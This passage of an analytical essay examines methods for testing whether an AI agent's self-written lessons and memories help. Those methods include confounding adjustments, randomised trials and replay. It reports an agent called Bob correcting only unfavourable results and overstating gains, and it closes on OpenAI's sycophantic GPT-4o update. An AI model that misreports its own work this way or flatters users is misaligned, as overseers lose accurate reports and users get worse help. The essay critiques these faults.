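|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80 | 45% | 20 | 40% |
| Easy | 10 | 75% | 90 | 70% |
| All | 90 | 48% | 110 | 65% |

Over all sessions, the lesson appears to make results 16 points worse, because the sessions with it are mostly hard and those without it are mostly easy. An office that deleted lessons with negative differences would delete this one and lose the 5 points it adds in every session that uses it.

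Comparing hard sessions with hard ones and easy with easy recovers the true 5 points, so this is the most useful adjustment for records like Bob's. It rests on the demanding assumption that, within a category, whether the lesson loads is unrelated to how the session would have gone without it. Someone also has to sort the sessions, and even a few mistakes make the estimate much less accurate. The next table shows how the estimate changes in the same example when some sessions are put in the wrong category.

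| Sessions in the wrong category | Apparent effect in "hard" sessions | Apparent effect in "easy" sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5 points | +5 points |
| 1 in 20 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 1 in 5 | −10 | −13 |

When one session in five is put in the wrong category, the lesson looks clearly harmful in both categories, although it actually helps in both. Among sessions labelled hard, those without the lesson now include many that were really easy.

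Bob's categories are probably less accurate than this example requires. They record the type of work, such as coding or monitoring, and two coding sessions can differ greatly in difficulty. In the first analysis, Bob also had to match each session to its category by looking for records within five minutes of each other. So −0.021 is weak evidence of harm, just as +0.30 was weak evidence of benefit.

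An analyst should adjust only for what was already true when a lesson loaded, which requires a record of when that happened. Bob suggests taking into account whether a session involved a merge conflict. That makes sense if the lesson loads after the conflict has begun. If the lesson loads earlier and prevents conflicts, comparing only sessions that had one would hide the benefit.

### Correcting only the unfavourable results

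The same lesson could look helpful in one of Bob's analyses and harmful in another.

| Subject of the lesson | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing files before a commit | +0.182 (693 sessions) | −0.153 (308 sessions) |
| Limiting the time spent choosing a task | +0.181 (693 sessions) | −0.358 (one part of the 812 sessions) |
| Checking web changes in a browser | +0.249 (577 sessions) | −0.08 (April) |

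*What 693 Sessions Taught Us About Which Lessons Actually Help* reports the favourable results for the first two lessons. The analyses draw on different sets of sessions, so a lesson's effect could have changed between them. But a change in the mix of work seems more likely, since both results for the file lesson were statistically significant.

Bob usually accepted the favourable results and looked for other explanations for the unfavourable ones. In April it automated this practice. *23 Harmful Lessons. Actually 2* (2026) describes a program that checks each apparently harmful lesson for signs of confounding. The program set aside 21 of the 23 lessons, ten of them because the lesson files no longer existed. Bob did not apply the same check to the helpful lessons.

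The next day, Bob removed the lessons with signs of confounding from its overall measure. *Fixing the Lesson Saved the Lesson, But Broke the Dashboard* (2026) reports that this raised the average difference from +0.002 to +0.060, and concludes that the lessons help on the whole. But Bob says that all 32 removed lessons had negative differences. Removing negative numbers from an average near zero will make it positive, even if every lesson is useless and the differences are due to chance.

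Bob's explanations also changed to fit the results. On 31 March, Bob said that progress-despite-blockers looked good because it loads in productive sessions. On 9 April, Bob cited the same lesson as one that looks bad because it loads in difficult periods. Either could be true, but an analyst who can choose between them after seeing the result can explain away both good and bad results.

Confounding probably inflates some of the favourable results too. One of Bob's consistently successful lessons covers the format of commit messages and loads when the phrase "commit message" appears. In the first analysis, a session's score depended partly on its commits, so sessions that produced commits would tend both to load the lesson and to score well, whether or not the advice helped. In the analysis of 17 March, this lesson loaded in 40% of sessions. Bob had said that any lesson loading in more than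 30% was probably confounded, but still listed this one as genuinely helpful.

These mistakes can lead an agent to remove lessons without good evidence. On 26 March, Bob reported in *When Lessons Learn to Find Themselves* (2026) that it had just archived six lessons as harmful. Five days later, it explained why comparisons of this kind cannot show that a lesson is harmful. Some of the six may have deserved removal, but an agent that no longer loads a lesson collects no more evidence about it.

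### Rules written after a run of failures

Another method is to compare the same assistant before and after a change. This avoids the question of which sessions load the lesson, but it has a serious problem when a failure prompts the change.

Suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task, regardless of how earlier tasks went. After every three failures in a row, it writes itself a rule that has no effect. Its success rate is 0% over the three tasks before each rule and averages 60% over the three tasks after. Three failures in a row happen about once every 24 tasks, so a busy assistant could see a false improvement like this every week.

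This is called regression to the mean. A bad run is partly bad luck, and the luck is unlikely to be as bad next time. The effect is smaller, but still large, when the trigger is less extreme. Suppose an assistant with an underlying success rate of 60% handles 20 tasks a week and rewrites its instructions after any week below 50%. Those weeks will average about 42% and the following weeks 60%, an apparent gain of 18 points even though the new instructions changed nothing.

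Evaluations of social programmes face the same problem. J-PAL's *Regression to the mean* gives the example of a programme for patients who had been in hospital at least twice in six months. Many would have had fewer admissions in the next six months without any help. The statistician Martin Bland points out that subtracting each case's starting level is not enough, because when two groups are compared, the group that started lower by chance will tend to show the bigger rise.

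Bob's procedure for improving its lessons is open to the same error. A model rewrites lessons with poor differences, and Bob then waits 14 days and measures them again. Some of those lessons had poor differences by chance and would have looked better the second time even without a rewrite.

It would be fairer to compare the success rate after the rule was written with the rate after other runs of three failures, when the assistant wrote no rule. If the rate recovers to 60% in both cases, the recovery is no evidence that the rule helped. Records from before the assistant could edit itself may include such runs, though the model and the work may have changed since then.

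### Success rates for single memories

An assistant may have thousands of memories, and someone has to decide which to keep. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a score that needs only two counters per memory. Every time the assistant retrieves the memory, it adds to one counter if the task succeeds and to the other if it fails. With equal weight for each retrieval,

Memory Worth = successes when retrieved / (successes + failures when retrieved).

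A memory that the assistant has never retrieved gets a score of 0.5. Simsek proves that the score approaches the probability of success on tasks where the assistant retrieves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the assistant keeps retrieving the memory and that this probability stays constant.

Simsek states that this probability is an association and does not show that the memory caused the success. Memory Worth contains even less information than Bob's differences, because it leaves out the sessions without the memory. In the example of hard and easy sessions, the helpful lesson would score 0.48, while a useless lesson that loaded only in easy sessions would score 0.70. Under the cut-offs Simsek uses in one experiment, the useless lesson would count as high-value and the helpful one as mixed.

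Simsek argues that favoring memories with high scores should improve results, whatever the reason for the scores. That is doubtful if the memories scored high because they came from easy tasks, since retrieving them does not make a hard task easier.

The evidence comes from simulations in which Simsek knew how useful each memory was. When the simulated agent retrieved 8 of 100 memories at random, the ranking by Memory Worth had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking after 10,000 tasks (1 would be perfect). The score works well here because random retrieval removes the confounding.

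In another simulation, 30 specialist memories were very useful, but the agent retrieved them only for hard tasks. The correlation fell to −0.33, so the score tended to rank better memories lower. Using only the hard tasks raised the correlation to +0.14, but the ranking was still poor.

A third simulation paired a valuable memory with a nearly worthless one. When the agent always retrieved them together, both scored about 0.49. The scores separated clearly only when the agent retrieved the valuable memory alone in about 30% of tasks. Collecting more records does not separate the scores if the agent always retrieves the two memories together.

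Memory Worth did better at finding outdated information. Simsek gave a simulated agent a memory about Czechoslovakia, then changed the questions so that the memory was wrong. The memory's score fell from about 0.97 to 0.17, while the other memories under study stayed above 0.7. Such a sharp fall is a good reason for a person to look at a memory, although harder tasks could also lower its score.

The score also requires someone to know whether each task succeeded. *Spatial Memory Agent* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar success rate to choose among memories for questions about images and space, but calculates it on practice questions with known answers and freezes it in deployment. The agent averaged 1.7 to 2.9 points more than the best alternative on five benchmarks, which suggests such a score can be useful where answers are available.

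### Following a memory through a session

An average cannot show whether the agent paid attention to a lesson. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined individual sessions instead. In their method, MemUse, a model reads the record of what happened before and after each memory entry reached the agent. The model judges whether the entry was relevant, accurate and new to the agent, whether the agent acted on it, and whether the action helped or harmed the work.

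The difficult part for the judge is deciding whether the agent acted on the entry. Suppose an entry advises adding a delay between repeated attempts to fetch data, and the agent adds one in its next step. If the agent had already planned to add it, the entry gets no credit. If the agent had only wondered whether a delay was needed, the judge leaves the question open. If the agent had looked at the code without mentioning a delay, the entry gets credit.

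To count as helpful, the action also needs a visible benefit, such as a check showing that the new behaviour works. The judge must read the relevant steps in full, and a program verifies that the judge has opened them.

Xu and colleagues applied MemUse to 8,000 attempts at the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three memory systems, one of them in two configurations. The agents solved between 72.7% and 73.4% of the tasks with memory and 73.0% without it, and the differences could all be due to chance. The averages alone don't show whether the agents ignored the memories or whether good and bad advice cancelled out.

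The records mainly suggest that agents did not use the entries they received. Between 72% and 99% of the entries in a typical delivery were irrelevant, depending on the system, and agents left 51% to 80% of the relevant ones unused. Only 714 entries led to an action.

| Effect of the action | Entries |
|---|---|
| Helped | 421 |
| Harmed | 16 |
| Made no difference | 64 |
| Unclear | 213 |

Tracing harmful uses to individual entries helps anyone who maintains a memory store. In a system called MemGovern, two entries accounted for 7 of the 10 harmful uses, so an engineer would know which entries to revise. A comparison of averages would probably never have identified them.

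The records can also give reason to doubt that a change caused a difference between averages. In 71 attempts, an agent with memory solved a task that all four attempts without memory had failed. The judge found a helpful use of the memory in only 6 of the 71, and in 64 the agent had not acted on any entry. If Bob found a large positive difference for a lesson that the agent had rarely acted on, confounding would be a more likely explanation than the lesson itself.

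### What the record of a session leaves open

An agent can use a memory helpfully without the memory changing the outcome. In 294 of the 8,000 attempts, the agent used a memory helpfully and solved the task. If all these successes had depended on the memory, the success rate should have risen by almost 4 points, unless memory caused losses elsewhere, but it did not rise nearly that much. About two thirds of all attempts with helpful use were on tasks that the agent solved every time without memory, so it would probably have solved them anyway.

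A memory's local effect can also differ from the task's outcome. The agent failed 23% of the tasks on which a memory had helped it, and it solved 5 of the 16 on which a memory had done harm. In one of those five, the agent followed a stored skill to the wrong part of the program, but it ran a test, noticed the mistake and repaired the right part.

Some effects leave no trace in the record for the judge to find. MemUse assesses harm only when the agent acts on an entry, so it would miss an irrelevant memory that distracts the agent or takes up space. It would also miss much of the benefit of warnings, which make up many of an assistant's lessons. If a warning stops the agent from deleting a file, the record contains no deletion, and the judge is instructed not to treat a failure that never happened as proof of benefit.

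The judge is another source of uncertainty, because Xu and colleagues did not measure how often it agrees with people. They also gave it the correct solution to each task. MemUse does not require this, but it may have made the verdicts more accurate than they would be in an office. The verdicts are best treated as evidence of how a memory may have mattered, while the size of the effect should be measured by comparing sessions with and without the memory.

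### Using dates and cut-offs

Two other designs can get more information from the same records. In an interrupted time series, the analyst measures the trend before a change, extends it, and compares the results after the change with that forecast. Suppose an assistant's success rate in four successive weeks is 52%, 54%, 56% and 58%. It then adopts a new instruction and scores 61% and 63% in the next two weeks. Comparing the averages before and after gives a gain of 7 points. But the earlier trend would have led to 60% and 62% without the change, so the better estimate is 1 point.

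This design assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. It suits an update scheduled in advance. It does not correct for regression to the mean, because a bad week that prompts the change also distorts the trend. A second series helps detect other causes. If success rises just as much on tasks where the new instruction never loads, a new model or easier work is a more likely explanation than the instruction.

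The design also needs many weeks of data without other changes. With 20 tasks a week, each weekly success rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a trend fitted to four weeks is very unreliable. An assistant that rewrites its instructions several times a week will seldom go long enough without another change.

The other design compares sessions on either side of a cut-off. MemGovern shows the agent previews of the ten entries that best match its search, so an entry that ranks eleventh is not shown. Sessions in which an entry ranks tenth should be much like those in which it ranks eleventh, so a difference in their results is better evidence of an effect than a difference between all sessions with and without the entry. The comparison assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off. It also measures the effect only where the entry is barely relevant enough to appear, and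 the effect may be much larger where the entry fits the task well.

Bob's records rarely allow this, because a keyword either appears in the conversation or does not. The limit of 20 lessons per session does create a cut-off, but only in sessions that match an unusually large number of lessons. Even with a suitable cut-off, few sessions fall close to it. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 700 comparable sessions, so if one session in twenty is close enough to use, the agent has to complete 14,000. At Bob's rate of just over 40 sessions a day, that would take most of a year, and the lesson would have to stay unchanged throughout.

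## Randomised withholding and replay

Comparing past sessions with and without a lesson is unreliable because the content of a session determines whether the lesson loads. Letting a coin flip decide whether a matching lesson loads removes this bias. In the earlier example, a helpful lesson's keywords matched 80 hard sessions and 10 easy ones, and the lesson seemed to make results 16 points worse. Suppose the software had flipped a coin at each match and left the lesson out on tails. Each group would then contain about 40 hard sessions and 5 easy ones. About 48% of the sessions with the lesson would succeed, compared with 43% of those without it, and the difference of 5 points is the lesson's true effect.

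Random assignment would also make the two groups alike, on average, in ways nobody recorded, such as the users' skill, whereas sorting sessions by difficulty cannot do this.

The software must decide at random whether to load or withhold the lesson before the lesson can affect the session, and it must record in both groups which sessions met the conditions for loading it. Suppose half of all sessions run into an error. Those sessions succeed 30% of the time and the others 90%, for an average of 60%. Suppose also that a lesson loads only after an error and has no effect. An analyst who compares the sessions that loaded the lesson (30%) with the whole control group (60%) will conclude that the lesson lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points, even though the software assigned the groups at random. The fair comparison is with control sessions that ran into the same error.

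*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Shuyang Zhang, 2026) shows that running the same task in both groups does not prevent this mistake, since the error may occur in one run and not the other. The review cites a study by Cho and Park in which runs that retrieved a skill did better than runs that did not. But on the tasks where the agent retrieved a skill, it did worse than it did on the same tasks with skills disabled.

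### Zero Context Loss

*Experimentation Is the Missing Evaluation Layer for Agent Memory* (Romitelli, 2026) describes a working version of this design. Romitelli built Zero Context Loss, a system that chooses which documents his AI agents receive. He worried about expert users, who know which architecture notes to ask for but would often have finished the task without them. A system that learns from their sessions credits the notes for successes that came from the users' skill.

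A trial in Zero Context Loss has four steps:

1. The system records a hypothesis: the proposed change, the alternative, the type of task and the measure that will decide the result. For example, it judges the inclusion of a document by success and the order of two documents by time taken.
2. When a session starts, the system decides at random whether to use it for a trial. The probability is between 20% and 40%, and is higher where the system has less evidence. A fair coin then puts the session in the treatment or the control group, before the agent sees any documents.
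3. The system stores the group with the session's identifier. A database rule prevents a repeated request from counting one session twice.
4. After the work, the system matches the groups to the recorded outcomes and compares their success rates.

Recording the measure before seeing the results takes little effort and guards against a common error. An analyst who can choose among success, time and text length afterwards will usually find that one of them improved.

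Romitelli found several faults while writing his post. He had set a minimum of 20 sessions, but the program never used that number, and the check that ran required only five outcomes in each group. With exactly five, the system's test can reach significance only if one group has five successes and the other has none, which covers two of the 36 possible results. If a document raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, one of these two results would occur about once in 360 trials. The system also closes each trial permanently after testing the data once, so it would discard nearly every useful change as inconclusive.

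The system can run eight trials at once for one type of task, and Romitelli calculates a 34% chance that at least one useless change will pass at the 5% level. That figure applies only once the groups are much larger, because with small groups the test almost never reaches significance and so rarely gives false alarms.

A more basic fault is that the database stores success as true or false without specifying who decides or on what evidence. If users or the agent report their own success, the trial may measure how a document changes those reports rather than actual success. Random assignment cannot correct this, even though the result comes with a p-value. The published query also counts only sessions with a recorded outcome. If a confusing document makes users give up without recording one, those failures are left out of the treatment group and the document looks better than it is.

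### How many sessions a trial needs

Let p₁ be the success rate without the change and p₂ the rate with it. In a group of n sessions, the observed rate varies by chance with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's adds the two variances. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error. Solving for n gives

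n per group = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The last column of the table assumes that the lesson is relevant in 5% of sessions.

| Change in success rate | Sessions per group | Relevant sessions in total | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 770 | 15,400 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 3,120 | 62,400 |

*Deconfounding Your Agent Experiments* (2026), a post by the agent Bob, reports that Bob runs 30 to 40 sessions a day. At that rate, the larger improvement would take 13 to 17 months to detect and the smaller one at least four years.

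Romitelli gives half as many sessions per group for the same two improvements, 194 and 782. His figures match a formula that allows for chance variation in only one group, as if the success rate without the change were already known. A trial with 194 sessions per group would detect the rise to 60% only about half the time.

An uneven split needs more sessions to detect the same effect. In *Do Your Agent's Lessons Actually Help?*, Bob planned to withhold 10% of matched lessons at random. This would leave fewer sessions without a useful lesson than an even split would, but detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 2,170 matched sessions instead of 770.

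Testing many lessons at once takes fewer sessions than testing them one at a time. The software decides at random, separately for each lesson, whether to include it, so every session provides evidence about all the lessons that matched it. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) does this on benchmarks with ASSAY, a method that includes each skill at random and compares average results with and without it on each task. Using these comparisons to choose skills for each task improved all seven models tested on AppWorld. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, it did not help GPT-5.1 or Sonnet 4.5.

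The same skill can help on one task and harm another, so its average effect may hide large differences between tasks. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) reports that when ASSAY tested 103 skills on 15 tasks, more than 90% of the skills had effects that varied by over 40 percentage points between tasks. Some of that range must be due to chance. If an agent solves each task half the time, a skill with no effect would typically show a 40-point range across 15 tasks when each estimate comes from about 38 runs with the skill and 38 without.

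### Bob's tests with lessons switched off

Bob has also tested its lessons on prepared tasks, which can measure a lesson's effect only if the lesson applies to them. It began with programming puzzles, and the model passed all of them with or without the lesson under test. The lessons covered matters such as when to give up on a stalled task, which never come up when writing a single function (Bob, 2026, *Why Coding Puzzles Can't Test Behavioral Lessons*).

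Bob then wrote scenarios closer to its daily work, such as resolving a merge conflict or saving only the relevant file. It ran each scenario once with all its lessons and once with none.

| Test in 2026 | Passed with lessons | Passed without lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April, morning | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 7 April, evening | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 8 April, first run | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| 8 April, second run | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
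| May | 30 of 32 | 29 of 32 |

In the first test, a different scenario failed in each condition. *Do Behavioral Lessons Actually Help?* calls this a sign that the lessons had an effect, but with one run of each scenario, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Bob announced the second result as a 33% improvement. The next day, after two more runs showed no difference, Bob wrote in *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate* (2026) that the result probably wasn't real. The three scenarios that failed without lessons had already given inconsistent results in earlier tests. Even if the lessons did nothing, three changed results would all be improvements or all be declines one time in four.

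Over the three runs of the nine scenarios, the agent passed 24 of 27 with lessons and 21 of 27 without. By the formula above, detecting a difference of this size would take about 19 runs, rather than the ten Bob estimates, and the result would still apply only to those nine scenarios.

The May test used a newer model and a model judge. *The 3% Problem* (Bob, 2026) reports that the lessons helped in two scenarios and hurt in one, and concludes that they help on balance, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +14 points. If results with and without the lessons kept differing at the same rate, establishing a 3-point gain would take about 745 scenarios. Bob sensibly decided not to build a system to suppress lessons in particular situations because of one bad result.

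Tests of this size can show that a set of lessons breaks the agent or rescues it from nearly constant failure, but they cannot measure a modest effect. The agent passed 29 of 32 scenarios without lessons, so lessons could have added at most three passes.

### Treating one assistant as the subject

Doctors can use an N-of-1 trial to find out whether a drug works for a particular patient. The patient takes the drug in some periods and a placebo in others, in random order. The same design could test a new rule in a single user's assistant, with the rule switched on in some weeks and off in others.

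The number of weeks matters as well as the number of sessions, because sessions in the same week share the same conditions. With 20 sessions a week, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 38 weeks if all the weeks are alike, and about 58 if the underlying success rate varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 8 points. The random order also matters, because if a user switches the rule on when work is quiet, the result mixes the rule's effect with the effect of the quieter period.

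A micro-randomised trial randomises much more often. Klasnja and colleagues described this design in 2015 for health apps that send brief suggestions, such as a prompt to take a walk. Each time a suggestion could be useful, the app randomly sends or withholds it, and researchers measure what the person does soon afterwards. For an assistant, each moment when a lesson matches would be a decision point, and a single session may contain several.

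Measuring the immediate result can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the rule about empty inputs raises the share of programs that handle an empty file from 40% to 80%. Twenty programs in each group would be enough to detect that. But this measure would also count the rule as a success on the nightly import, where handling the empty file is wrong. The immediate result can show that the assistant followed the rule, but a later measure is still needed to show how that affected the user's work.

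Sessions running at the same time can affect each other, for example by competing for a limited service. freeCodeCamp describes a test in which half the users get priority access to a better model. Their sessions lengthen the queue for everyone else, so the control group does worse than it would have without the test. A switchback test avoids this by giving everyone the same version for a period, then switching everyone to the other. It resembles an N-of-1 trial with the whole service as the subject, and also needs enough periods to average out the differences between them.

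### An assistant that keeps learning

These designs assume that one period or session does not affect the next. A doctor can wait for a drug to leave the patient's body before starting the next period, but an assistant's memory does not fade in the same way. Deleting a rule also leaves in place any work the rule influenced. For example, an assistant with the empty-input rule might add a check to a shared program, and a later session without the rule would still use that program.

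This problem is called carry-over. *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (2026) illustrates it with a scenario where two versions of an assistant share a memory. One version notes that a customer prefers blunt summaries, and the other reads the note the next day. The test shows a four-point gain that fades within two weeks of release. The post gives no data from a real test, though the mechanism is plausible.

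Carry-over often makes the two conditions look more alike. If a rule adds 10 points, but half of the sessions without it benefit from its earlier effects, the measured difference is 5 points. Detecting this smaller difference takes about four times as many sessions. Carry-over can also exaggerate a benefit, for instance if sessions with the rule leave problems that later sessions without it have to fix.

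Separate memory stores for the two groups would prevent much of this, but each version would then learn from only half the work. Discarding the first few sessions after every switch helps only with effects that fade. Romitelli suggests assigning people to groups instead of sessions, which would at least keep each person on one version, but a small office would have too few people for this to work.

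The control version can also change during the trial. In Zero Context Loss, for example, the system updates its estimates of each document's value between sessions. An assistant that fails on an empty file without the withheld rule might even write the rule again, and then both versions in the trial would have it.

Freezing the assistant's other instructions would keep other changes from affecting the comparison, but it would also stop the assistant from learning for months. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) instead compares two otherwise identical agents that operate desktop software, one that builds up a library of skills and one whose library stays empty. This gives a stable measure of the whole library's value, but not of any one skill's. The benefit varied between kinds of software, and repeated revision did not always improve the skills.

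Later changes may also depend on earlier ones. If an assistant writes a tool and then a skill that uses it, withholding only the tool breaks the skill, so the trial has to withhold both and measure their joint effect. The value of a new change may depend on which others are in place, but ten changes can form 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test.

Many systems use a bandit, an algorithm that gives more sessions to whichever version seems to be doing better. This exposes fewer sessions to a bad change but biases a simple comparison of averages. Suppose a useless lesson leaves the success rate at 50%. The assistant tries it in four sessions, drops it if fewer than two succeed, and otherwise tries it in four more. After an unlucky start, the assistant collects no further results that could bring the average back up, whereas later results tend to pull a lucky start back toward 50%. The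 recorded success rate therefore averages about 45%, which makes the lesson look about 5 points worse than it is.

Bob describes a further problem with its own bandit, which learned to suppress a lesson that loads in hard sessions. Bob's remedy is to set a minimum probability of including such lessons, which preserves some evidence about them but does not make the comparison fair. To correct for a bandit's choices, the software has to record the probability of including the lesson at each decision, so that an analyst can give more weight to unlikely choices. It is simpler to reserve some sessions in which a fair coin decides whether to include the lesson, and to keep that probability fixed until the trial ends.

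### Trials in live work

No published trial appears to have randomly withheld individual self-written changes during live work and measured the outcomes independently. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) reports the closest test, which was of a whole memory feature. Copilot's coding agents store facts about a software project along with the locations of the code that supports them. For example, a memory might record that three files must contain the same version number. Before using a memory, a later agent checks the code at those locations.

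GitHub ran an A/B test of coding agents with and without memory. Such tests normally assign a version to each user or task at random. Developers merged 90% of the pull requests written with memory and 83% of those written without it. This is better evidence than an agent's own report, because the developer decides whether to merge. But merged code can still contain bugs, and we can't tell from this result which memories helped.

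GitHub reports a p-value below 0.00001 but not the number of pull requests, the length of the test or the unit it assigned at random. By the usual calculation, a p-value that low implies at least about 900 pull requests in each group. If GitHub assigned whole projects or users to a group but counted each pull request as independent, the p-value would overstate the evidence.

Bob has also run a live trial on how much background material it receives. Sessions with more material had looked much better, but they had also used a better model, so Bob randomly gave the shorter version to 30% of the better model's sessions. *More Context, More Output* (2026) explains that the longer version includes the complete set of lessons and more of Bob's journal and other records, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the lessons. After 69 sessions, Bob reported almost no difference in quality, as scored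 by a model judge.

Some of these sessions may also not have been randomised. By 14 March, Bob had recorded two sessions with the longer version and none with the shorter since the coin flips began. A day later, it reported 54 with the longer and 11 with the shorter. Bob was completing about 35 sessions a day, so some of the 54 probably came from before the coin flips. A 30% share of the 65 sessions would also have given the shorter version about 20, not 11.

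### Running the same state twice

Replay means restoring an earlier state and running the assistant from there with and without a change. It avoids the long wait for relevant sessions and can prevent carry-over, because the tester resets everything between runs. *MemCredit* (Quanjiang Guo, Ben Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to measure the effect of single memories in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Most of these memories concern the task in progress, so they are not lasting changes, but the same method could test a stored lesson.

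They define the credit of a memory m relative to a set S of other memories:

credit of m given S = V(S with m) − V(S),

where V is the expected score when the agent acts from that state with those memories. A memory's credit therefore depends on what else the agent can see. Suppose two notes both record that the March sales file is empty.

| Notes available | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
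| Note A only | 70% |
| Note B only | 70% |
| Both | 70% |

Removing either note from the full set doesn't change the score, so both appear worthless, but an office that deleted both would lose 30 points. MemCredit therefore also measures each memory alongside smaller, randomly chosen sets of other memories. When there are no other notes, note A gets a credit of 30 points.

For each measurement, the researchers rebuild a recorded state, check that it matches the original, and run the agent from it twice, once with the memory and once without. Each run scores +1 if the agent's next action completes the task, −1 if the action is impossible or repeats an earlier failure, and 0 otherwise. In 86.9% of 1,041 comparisons, the memory made no difference. The average credit was 0.176 after a failure and 0.029 elsewhere. A memory's credit was almost unrelated to how closely it matched the current situation.

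These results do not mean that 87% of the memories were useless. The main figures come from removing one memory from the full set, which hides the value of duplicates. The score also covers only one action, so it misses the benefit of a memory that helps ten steps later. Finally, the researchers ran each pair only once, although separate runs of a whole task sometimes ended differently even with settings meant to make the model give the same output each time.

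Quanjiang Guo and colleagues then trained a small program to predict credit and used it to choose memories. The agent completed 86.6% of 134 new tasks, compared with 65.7% using keyword search and 82.8% using the best competing method. The lead over that method is only five tasks, and repeated runs varied by up to 3 percentage points, so the advantage over keyword search is much better established.

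*CausalEvo* (Yuchen Zhang, 2026) applies paired runs to lasting rules for medical calculations. The agent keeps four rules at a time. In each round after the first, a model proposes two more, and the system compares sets of four that share three rules and differ in one. Keeping the number of rules constant separates the effect of a rule's content from the effect of having more rules, though a rule's length and position can still affect the comparison. Six comparisons link all six candidates, and the system uses them to estimate which four to keep.

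On 120 test cases, the agent got 60.0% right with the final rules and 51.7% without any. The rules corrected 22 answers and spoiled 12. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.8 to 17.5 points, which includes zero. To test whether the estimated values of the rules mattered, Yuchen Zhang ran a version that shuffled those values among the rules before choosing which rules to use. On a separate set of 24 cases, the real values led to 17 correct answers and the shuffled ones to 15, a difference of 8.3 points with an interval from −4.2 to 25. The small samples also affect the choice of rules, because each round's six comparisons use only three cases with known answers.

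Comparing runs in pairs shows rescues and breakages separately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving both versions the same tasks and, where possible, the same random choices. It cites Tank and Nama's study of nearly 6,000 runs, in which the best skills stood out mainly because they broke fewer tasks. However, Shuyang Zhang warns that a changed result in one pair does not prove that the skill changed the task's chance of success. If an agent solves a task half the time with or without the skill, 25% of pairs of independent runs will show a false rescue and another 25% a false breakage. Distinguishing these from real effects requires repeated runs of the same task.

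Some evaluations save money by reusing recorded scores instead of running the agent again. To test a rule for when to load a skill, the evaluator looks up the score with the skill if the rule would load it, and the score without it otherwise. This method can show a gain even when the skill has no effect. Suppose the success rate is 50% with or without the skill, and the record contains one run of each kind for each task. A rule that picks the better run for each task would appear to succeed 75% of the time. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) checks for this by shuffling the labels that say which runs had the skill. Shuffling removes any real effect, so any remaining gain comes from the evaluation. The paper also tests rules on runs that weren't used to build them.

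### Which work can be replayed

Replaying real work requires restoring what the assistant had at the time, including files, database entries and software versions. The assistant's memory must go back to the same date too, or it may contain a note about how the task ended. The replayed assistant must be unable to send emails, make payments or change live records. Yuchen Zhang suggests that medical-record searches could meet these conditions, with each run given the same request and the same copy of the records, and a reset between runs.

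Programming tasks are often suitable for replay, because version control preserves the old code and a container can isolate the run. Summarising a stored document is even easier to replay. A negotiation with a supplier is much harder, because a different first email would have brought a different reply. A simulated supplier can answer the new email, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

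Replaying a past session means running it again both with and without the change. If the tester selected sessions because they failed and compared only a new run with the recorded outcome, regression to the mean would make the new run look better even if the change did nothing. A random sample of past sessions also gives a better estimate of the change's effect on ordinary work than a collection of memorable failures.

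Replay still requires a way to tell which result is better, but hindsight may help. Someone who replays the nightly import a month later knows it should have stopped at the empty file, and can check whether it does so with and without the rule.

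## User reactions and large-scale comparison tests

A company with many users can randomly assign them the old or new version of an assistant and compare the results within days. The group with the old version shows what happens without the change. Tab, the code-completion tool in the AI code editor Cursor, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. At that rate, the 74,000 observations needed to detect a one-point effect arrive in about 16 seconds.

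The company usually records only how users react, such as how they rate an answer and whether they come back the next day, accept an edit or complain. These reactions are proxies for whether the assistant helped. A larger test measures the reactions more precisely, but it doesn't make them better proxies.

Suppose an assistant does good work in 70% of sessions, and users click thumbs-up after 10% of the good sessions and 4% of the bad ones. After a change makes the assistant more flattering, it does good work in only 68% of sessions, but users click thumbs-up after 12% of the good ones and 6% of the bad ones. The overall thumbs-up rate rises from 8.2% to 10.1%. With 100,000 sessions in each group, chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise, so a company relying on that rate would confidently release the worse assistant.

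### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's engineers made this change, not the assistant, but they faced the same measurement problem as someone judging a self-modification. They had to decide whether a lasting change helped people without knowing how things turned out for them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. In the training stage it describes, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

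The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward.

Before the release, OpenAI's tests on prepared conversations generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. An A/B test also seemed to show that users liked the new model. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users.

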